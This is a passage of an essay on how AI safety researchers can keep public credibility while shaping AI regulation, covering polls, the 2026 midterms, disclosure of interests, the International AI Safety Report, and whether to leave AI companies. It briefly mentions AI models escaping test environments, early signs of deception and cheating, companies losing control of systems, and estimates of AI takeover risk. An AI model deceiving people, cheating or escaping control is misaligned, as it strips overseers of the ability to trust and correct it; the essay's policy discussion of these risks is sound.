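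Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a later survey of 5,154 adults, conducted in July 2026, in which majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation of AI (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans). Both surveys came before Trump's posts, so neither can show whether Republicans have since followed him, as they followed their leaders on climate change.

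### Leaders, employees and independent researchers

Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found that the public was worried about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

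It isn't clear how much of this was new. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which the importance people gave to AI rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. But 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. Coxon may have made people think more about AI without worsening their opinion of it. Only 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, while 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, so people did not simply adopt his view of the danger.

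The same poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A person who distrusts the companies has good reason to want somebody else to check their work. Trust was also low in Anthropic's own survey of almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025, where only 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions about how AI develops, according to tokenfeed's *americans trust ai companies less than almost anything else*.

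People who distrust Altman or Amodei can still trust their companies' researchers, or trust university researchers more than either. The closest thing to a poll that separates these groups is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute. University researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits were among the most popular answers to a question about whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. A fifth of respondents trusted nobody. That share rose to 29% among conservatives and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so people who fear AI do not necessarily trust those who warn about it.

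The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, has an interest in these results. The survey also grouped company executives and engineers together. So there is some evidence that people trust independent researchers more than companies, but almost none about researchers who, like Hubinger, work for a company and criticise it. Speaking against an employer's interest should make them more believable, but anyone who thinks fear of AI is good for business will take Hubinger's criticism as marketing.

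### More influence, less access to the president

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that the industry's campaign groups had done badly, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Transformer's publisher gets money from some of the donors who fund AI safety, so it may be inclined to see pro-safety groups as successful. For the same reason, its more cautious finding that AI did not decide the election is easier to believe. The candidates safety groups supported may have won mostly because it was a good year for Democrats.

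The field clearly gained influence. In 2023 its members could get senators to attend a forum, and in 2026 a Republican who had led the fight against state regulation sponsored a bill to let the government block dangerous models. Researchers deserve some of the credit because they had supplied the arguments and many of the proposals. The July attack and Coxon's resignation gave politicians a reason to use them.

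Access to the White House, however, became harder for safety researchers, though not for company leaders, whom three-quarters of Americans distrust. Researchers who wanted to warn Trump about AI companies now had to do so as members of what he called a conspiracy. Altman met Trump in September, days before the "hoax" posts, and on 29 September Trump held a meeting with AI executives, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

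None of this shows whether the public has lost trust in AI safety researchers. The conditions that divided Americans over climate scientists are now present, with Trump on one side and mostly Democratic politicians on the other. If a poll in 2027 finds that few Republicans trust AI safety researchers, it will be hard to tell how much of that distrust is new, because hardly anyone asked Republicans about it before September 2026.

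## Choices open to AI safety researchers who want to shape regulation

AI safety researchers can try to protect their credibility by offering policy options, separating research from lobbying, disclosing their interests and staying out of party politics. Each of these may somewhat reduce their influence. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on AI safety researchers, so the evidence comes from other fields, from theory and from a few recent episodes.

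### Offering options instead of one policy

A researcher acting as Pielke's honest broker would show a legislator several ways to regulate advanced AI and estimate the effects of each. The options might include no new law, compulsory incident reports, independent audits, licences, and a halt in training. She could say that incident reports reveal an escape from a test environment only after it has happened, that audits might catch some dangerous models before release, and that a halt would prevent more harm but delay the benefits of AI. The legislator would then decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

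A researcher who only estimates what audits would cost can help even legislators who hate licensing. She also doesn't have to defend the details of a bill, which are mostly outside her expertise. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, warns that good recommendations are hard to write and that advisers who say something stupid lose credibility. It favors explaining the danger instead, because officials who never understood the reason for a rule will drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

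The best objection is Szilard's, that people who hear a warning need to know how to escape the danger. The CeSIA essay cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that raising awareness without concrete proposals can backfire by encouraging people to race or to start new AI companies. This has happened at least once. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligence was part of the reason OpenAI was founded.

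The experiments on advocacy also suggest that recommending one policy usually does little harm to a scientist's credibility, so offering a list of options instead gives her little extra protection on uncontroversial questions. A list is more useful when her research can't settle the choice, such as whether to license companies or make them pay for the harm they cause.

### Separate organisations for research and advocacy

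If researchers who test an AI model take no position on a bill, a senator who dislikes the bill may still trust their results. For a similar reason, the American Physical Society kept its 1987 study of beam weapons separate from its council's policy statement. The CeSIA essay argues that mature policy fields have both insiders and outsiders, and that a cautious organisation can let others be blunt. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside international summits, has invited officials to hear Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity.

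This arrangement could fail if one group's campaigning makes people trust the whole field less. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another essay from the AI safety community, describes credibility with sceptics as something the whole movement shares. But the protest experiments found little or no loss of trust in a protester's colleagues, so a testing organisation would probably lose less trust over someone else's unpopular campaign than over its own.

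The separation between research and lobbying also has to go beyond separate names. The Center for AI Safety does research and has a lobbying arm that co-sponsored SB 1047, so opponents of the bill have an obvious reason to doubt the center's research. Separate boards, staff and donors would be harder to attack, but they are expensive, and few people give large sums to AI safety.

Someone also has to do the advocacy. The CeSIA essay counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. It also cites figures showing that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. If every organisation chooses research to protect its reputation, officials will hear mostly from companies.

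### Disclosing funders, employers and shares

When researchers disclose their interests, listeners can allow for them. An interest that opponents discover later looks like one the researcher was hiding. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in an AI testing company only after critics of SB 1047 had drawn attention to it. The CeSIA essay says at the start that its author runs a think tank that does the kind of work the essay recommends, and tells readers to "discount accordingly".

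A full disclosure would cover the researcher's salary, grants and shares, including shares she has not yet received. It would also cover her donors' investments, such as Moskovitz's and Tallinn's in Anthropic.

Disclosing an interest doesn't remove the bias, and it may make her less credible. Giving up the interest should help more. Jacob Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is better evidence of impartiality than simply claiming it, because few people would give up that much money just to look impartial. Most researchers can't afford to, and those who can may still have reputations that depend on the danger being real.

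### Parties and unrelated causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how seriously she took the asteroid, and anyone who disagreed with her about zoning would have a reason to ignore her. According to the essay, AI safety researchers must take sides on licences, export controls and treaties, but should keep their other opinions out of public view. It also recommends that their organisations cultivate allies in both parties and endorse nobody, except perhaps on AI safety grounds.

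This is good advice about unrelated causes, because a researcher's opinion on housing doesn't help the case for AI regulation. One reader objected that many people in the field see these causes as parts of one problem, society's failure to coordinate. That may be true, but a legislator can accept the case for testing AI models without agreeing that other social problems have the same cause.

Party endorsements are harder to judge because nobody has tested an endorsement about AI alone in the way that Nature's endorsement of Biden was tested. That endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and changed few opinions of the candidates. Another reader argued that the left was the field's natural ally, and that avoiding it had led safety-minded people into AI companies as "enablers" of the race. The essay's author replied that Republicans were in power and would still matter after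 the midterms.

The election strengthened that reply in one way, by leaving neither party able to regulate AI alone before 2029. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but any bill they pass will need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Researchers who become identified with the Democrats would give up votes they need, although Trump's attacks will lead some Republicans to identify them with the Democrats anyway.

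### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Researchers can also work through an assessment body, as climate scientists do through the IPCC. One example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which came out of Britain's 2023 AI summit. The British government appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it and pays for its secretariat, which is part of Britain's AI Security Institute. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide what it says.

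The report reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies. It comes out roughly once a year, and in October 2025 Bengio's team added shorter Key Updates to keep up with the technology. At the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* lists early signs of deception and cheating among these concerns.

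The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may come from the same country or institution. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN supports the panel from existing budgets and voluntary contributions. Like the IPCC's reports, the panel's annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

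Both bodies review other people's research, as the IPCC does, but governments don't have to approve their reports line by line. This makes the reports quicker to produce and harder for diplomats to weaken, but easier for a minister to disown.

The comparison with climate science is weakest on evidence. Public agencies in many countries measure the temperature, and a sceptic like Richard Muller could rebuild the record himself. AI companies own the most advanced models, the records of how they trained them and many of the test results. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". An assessment panel that depends on published research would not find out about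 the loss of control either.

Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessments. A fixed, public list of required tests would also help, because a company's failure to publish a result would then be a warning.

Bengio also advocates for policy while chairing the assessment, two roles that the IPCC tries to keep apart. In September 2026 he urged the UN Security Council to act against "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Critics of the assessment can now say that its chairman had already made up his mind.

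The assessment's restraint has also disappointed some people on the chairman's own side. The CeSIA essay quotes the campaigner Connor Leahy, who found it "disheartening" that the first Key Update did not discuss superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control. If the chairman stopped campaigning, he would be harder to attack, but the campaign would lose one of its most respected scientists. The simplest solution is to have different people chair the assessment and campaign, since the field now has enough prominent scientists to fill both roles.

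### Whether to build a mass movement

The CeSIA essay argues that governments already know of useful safety measures but lack the political will to impose them. It cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, who tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. He later raised the lower figure to about 19%. These are one person's guesses, but anyone who believes them has good reason to move money from research to persuasion, since few research papers could cut the risk by 26 points.

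The essay mainly recommends more private conversations with the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers. It estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. One meeting would not be enough. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations with campaigners moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so the essay calls for officials to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

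Others want to mobilise the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a report by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The report argues that these movements could put necessary pressure on companies and politicians. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks AI safety can never match the industry's money unless it joins forces with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, makes a similar case from experience. Climate advocates spent years on better graphs and frightening forecasts, which often left people feeling helpless, and had more success once schoolchildren and other non-experts took up the cause.

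Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes this approach. He thinks a mass movement would adopt misguided proposals and could ruin the field's two main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation. He also worries that people would associate serious organisations with protesters they regard as cranks. The Center for AI Safety faced this risk when clips surfaced in which John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, had said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. It parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the words.

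Campaigners also worry about dividing people along party lines. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt in AI development, told Transformer that his movement must avoid the climate movement's polarisation "at all costs". The CeSIA essay's reply that AI policy is already partisan is weak, because in July 2026 majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, and a badly run campaign could lose one of those majorities.

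Confrontational protest sometimes helps more moderate groups. Insulate Britain's members blocked major roads, and although the public disliked the roadblocks, Social Change Lab credits the group with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. This may work less well for AI, which already has powerful defenders, whereas no British party depended on opposing insulation. Mass movements can also be slow. Britain's abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and waited twenty years for a ban on the slave trade.

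Events in 2026 did not clearly support either side. In March, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. Six months later, Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face influenced senators without any mass movement. That is also evidence against the CeSIA essay's doubt that dramatic incidents would convince officials. However, the essay had suggested that company employees could "quit with a viral tweet", and had said that a crisis leads to laws only if people have prepared the arguments beforehand, which researchers had done.

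Researchers can help a movement without leading it by giving the same briefing to a trade union, a church and a Republican senator, and letting each decide what to demand. This protects the researchers better than speaking at rallies, but gives them less control over what the movement asks for.

### Leaving the companies or staying

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He addressed people he had trained and people who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejected each company's belief that it had to win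 because its rivals were less responsible.

Researchers who leave can speak more freely and work for organisations that are not trying to build the most powerful model. Bengio suggested his own non-profit, LawZero, and said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was openly recruiting for it as well as giving moral advice.

Bengio accepted that there are "real reasons" to stay at AI companies, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Researchers there also have bargaining power, because few people can do their jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to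 give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

The researchers may be taking too much credit. OpenAI said its policies followed from what it saw in its own technology. Curi's sources said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. The researchers' influence also annoyed officials, who found the companies inconsistent.

Dissent can also be risky. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They disputed this in an open letter and said the firings could have a "chilling" effect on their colleagues, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). Another researcher, replying to the LessWrong post *safety researchers should take public stance*, wrote that a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce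 the researcher's influence inside the company.

Some people want safety researchers to stay inside AI companies so that they can raise the alarm at a critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three difficulties with this plan. Companies may show the key information only to senior staff, an employee can probably raise the alarm only once, and the evidence has to be clear enough for outsiders to understand. A junior researcher who stays for this reason may never see the evidence she would need.

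People often listen respectfully to former employees, but *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that having worked for an AI company may also damage a researcher's reputation. Coxon's case suggests that people who leave and people who stay can help each other. Coxon could speak freely because he had resigned, and Evan Hubinger could confirm his account because he still worked at the company. If every worried researcher followed Bengio's advice, the next person to resign would have nobody inside to back them up.

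The case for leaving is stronger for someone whose work mostly makes models more capable, or who has no influence over decisions, than for a senior safety researcher who can still change what the company does and is willing to say publicly when it refuses to change. Benton's choice is a compromise, because METR examines the companies' systems without being part of any of them, though it can do so only while they give it access.

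### The cost of silence

Researchers who keep quiet to protect their credibility may leave officials thinking there is little to worry about. The CeSIA essay describes a submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI, but they named no risks in the submission because they feared officials would dismiss the whole document over a risk they might not believe in. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. It had made a similar choice when it removed the page about risks from its website, which the essay's author now considers a mistake.

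The essay also reports a search of 1,534 submissions to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting. About a third mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". This is poor evidence of self-censorship, because many of the organisations probably never believed in dangers like superintelligence or takeover. Counting exact words also misses submissions that describe these dangers in other terms, and about 7% raised some form of losing control.

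But the ten organisations' caution could also damage their credibility. An official who later learns that they privately feared human extinction may feel misled and wonder what else they left out. Anthony Fauci had the same problem after he admitted adjusting his estimate of the herd immunity threshold. A researcher doesn't have to begin a first meeting with extinction, but she should be ready to give her real opinion if asked.

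### Speaking now or saving credibility

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to campaign for a bill this year. Her campaign would raise the chance of a good law by 2 percentage points. It would also make her look partisan. If a more serious danger appeared later, her warning would then raise the chance of a good response by 7 points instead of 10. If both outcomes matter equally and *q* is the chance that she will need the later warning, the campaign's overall effect in points is

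2 − 3*q*

This is positive if *q* is below two-thirds, so she should campaign even if she thinks she is somewhat more likely than not to need her credibility later.

Her answer depends heavily on when she expects dangerous AI to arrive, because a later warning is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Suppose that, if there is time, there is an 80% chance she will need to give one.

| When she expects dangerous AI | Chance of time for a later warning | Chance she will need it (*q*) | Effect of campaigning now |
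|---|---|---|---|
| In about two years | 30% | 24% | +1.3 points |
| Equally likely to be either date | 62.5% | 50% | +0.5 points |
| In about fifteen years | 95% | 76% | −0.3 points |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any human may exist within the next couple of years, so he belongs near the top row. A colleague who agrees with him about the danger but expects it in the 2040s could reasonably keep quiet for now. The colleague might think Benton reckless, and Benton might think the colleague timid, when they disagree only about dates.

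Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If a third of the damage to her credibility fades before she needs it, the loss falls from 3 points to 2, and campaigning is worthwhile unless she is certain to need the later warning. Her credibility has more time to recover if the danger is distant, so expecting AI to arrive late is not always a reason to keep quiet. Field spillover weakens the case for campaigning. If her campaign also takes 3 points in total from her colleagues' later warnings, it is worthwhile only when *q* is below one-third, and the undecided researcher in the middle row should keep quiet.

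Someone who always thinks the danger is two years away can also repeat the calculation every year and decide to speak each time. If each campaign lowers the value of her final warning by another 3 points, three campaigns will reduce it from 10 points to 1. But speaking early could increase her credibility if events prove her right. The CeSIA essay recommends publishing specific predictions in advance so that researchers get credit for them.

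### The duty to speak and the objection to expert rule

The calculation treats speaking only as a way of getting a good law. But someone who knows of a danger that others cannot see may owe them a warning, even if it reduces her influence. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge should report it without first asking whether people will be less likely to listen to her about the next bridge. James Franck and his colleagues gave a similar reason for their 1945 report. The duty to warn covers what the researcher knows and how sure she is, and perhaps what she thinks could reduce the danger. It does not clearly require her to campaign for a particular bill.

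The calculation also assumes she knows which law is good. About half of Americans want scientists to stay out of policy debates, perhaps partly because regulating AI involves choices about jobs, medicine, privacy and power as well as safety. Transformer's article on broadening the movement criticises the field's old belief that a few very clever people could save the world without anyone's permission. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asked how such a group could know how he feels. The same objection applies to persuading a thousand powerful officials in private.

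Bengio wrote in his appeal that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Many people would agree, but this is a value judgement, and his knowledge of AI gives him no special authority on it. Some voters might accept a very small risk in return for cures for common diseases. Researchers can estimate the risk and say how uncertain they are, but the people who would bear it should have a say in how much is acceptable.

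AI companies are not asking the public's permission either, so an expert who keeps quiet out of respect for democracy may leave the decision to a few executives. Researchers can meet part of the objection by campaigning first for rules that require companies to disclose tests and accidents. Such rules would burden companies, but they would give voters and legislators evidence and leave them to decide how to respond.
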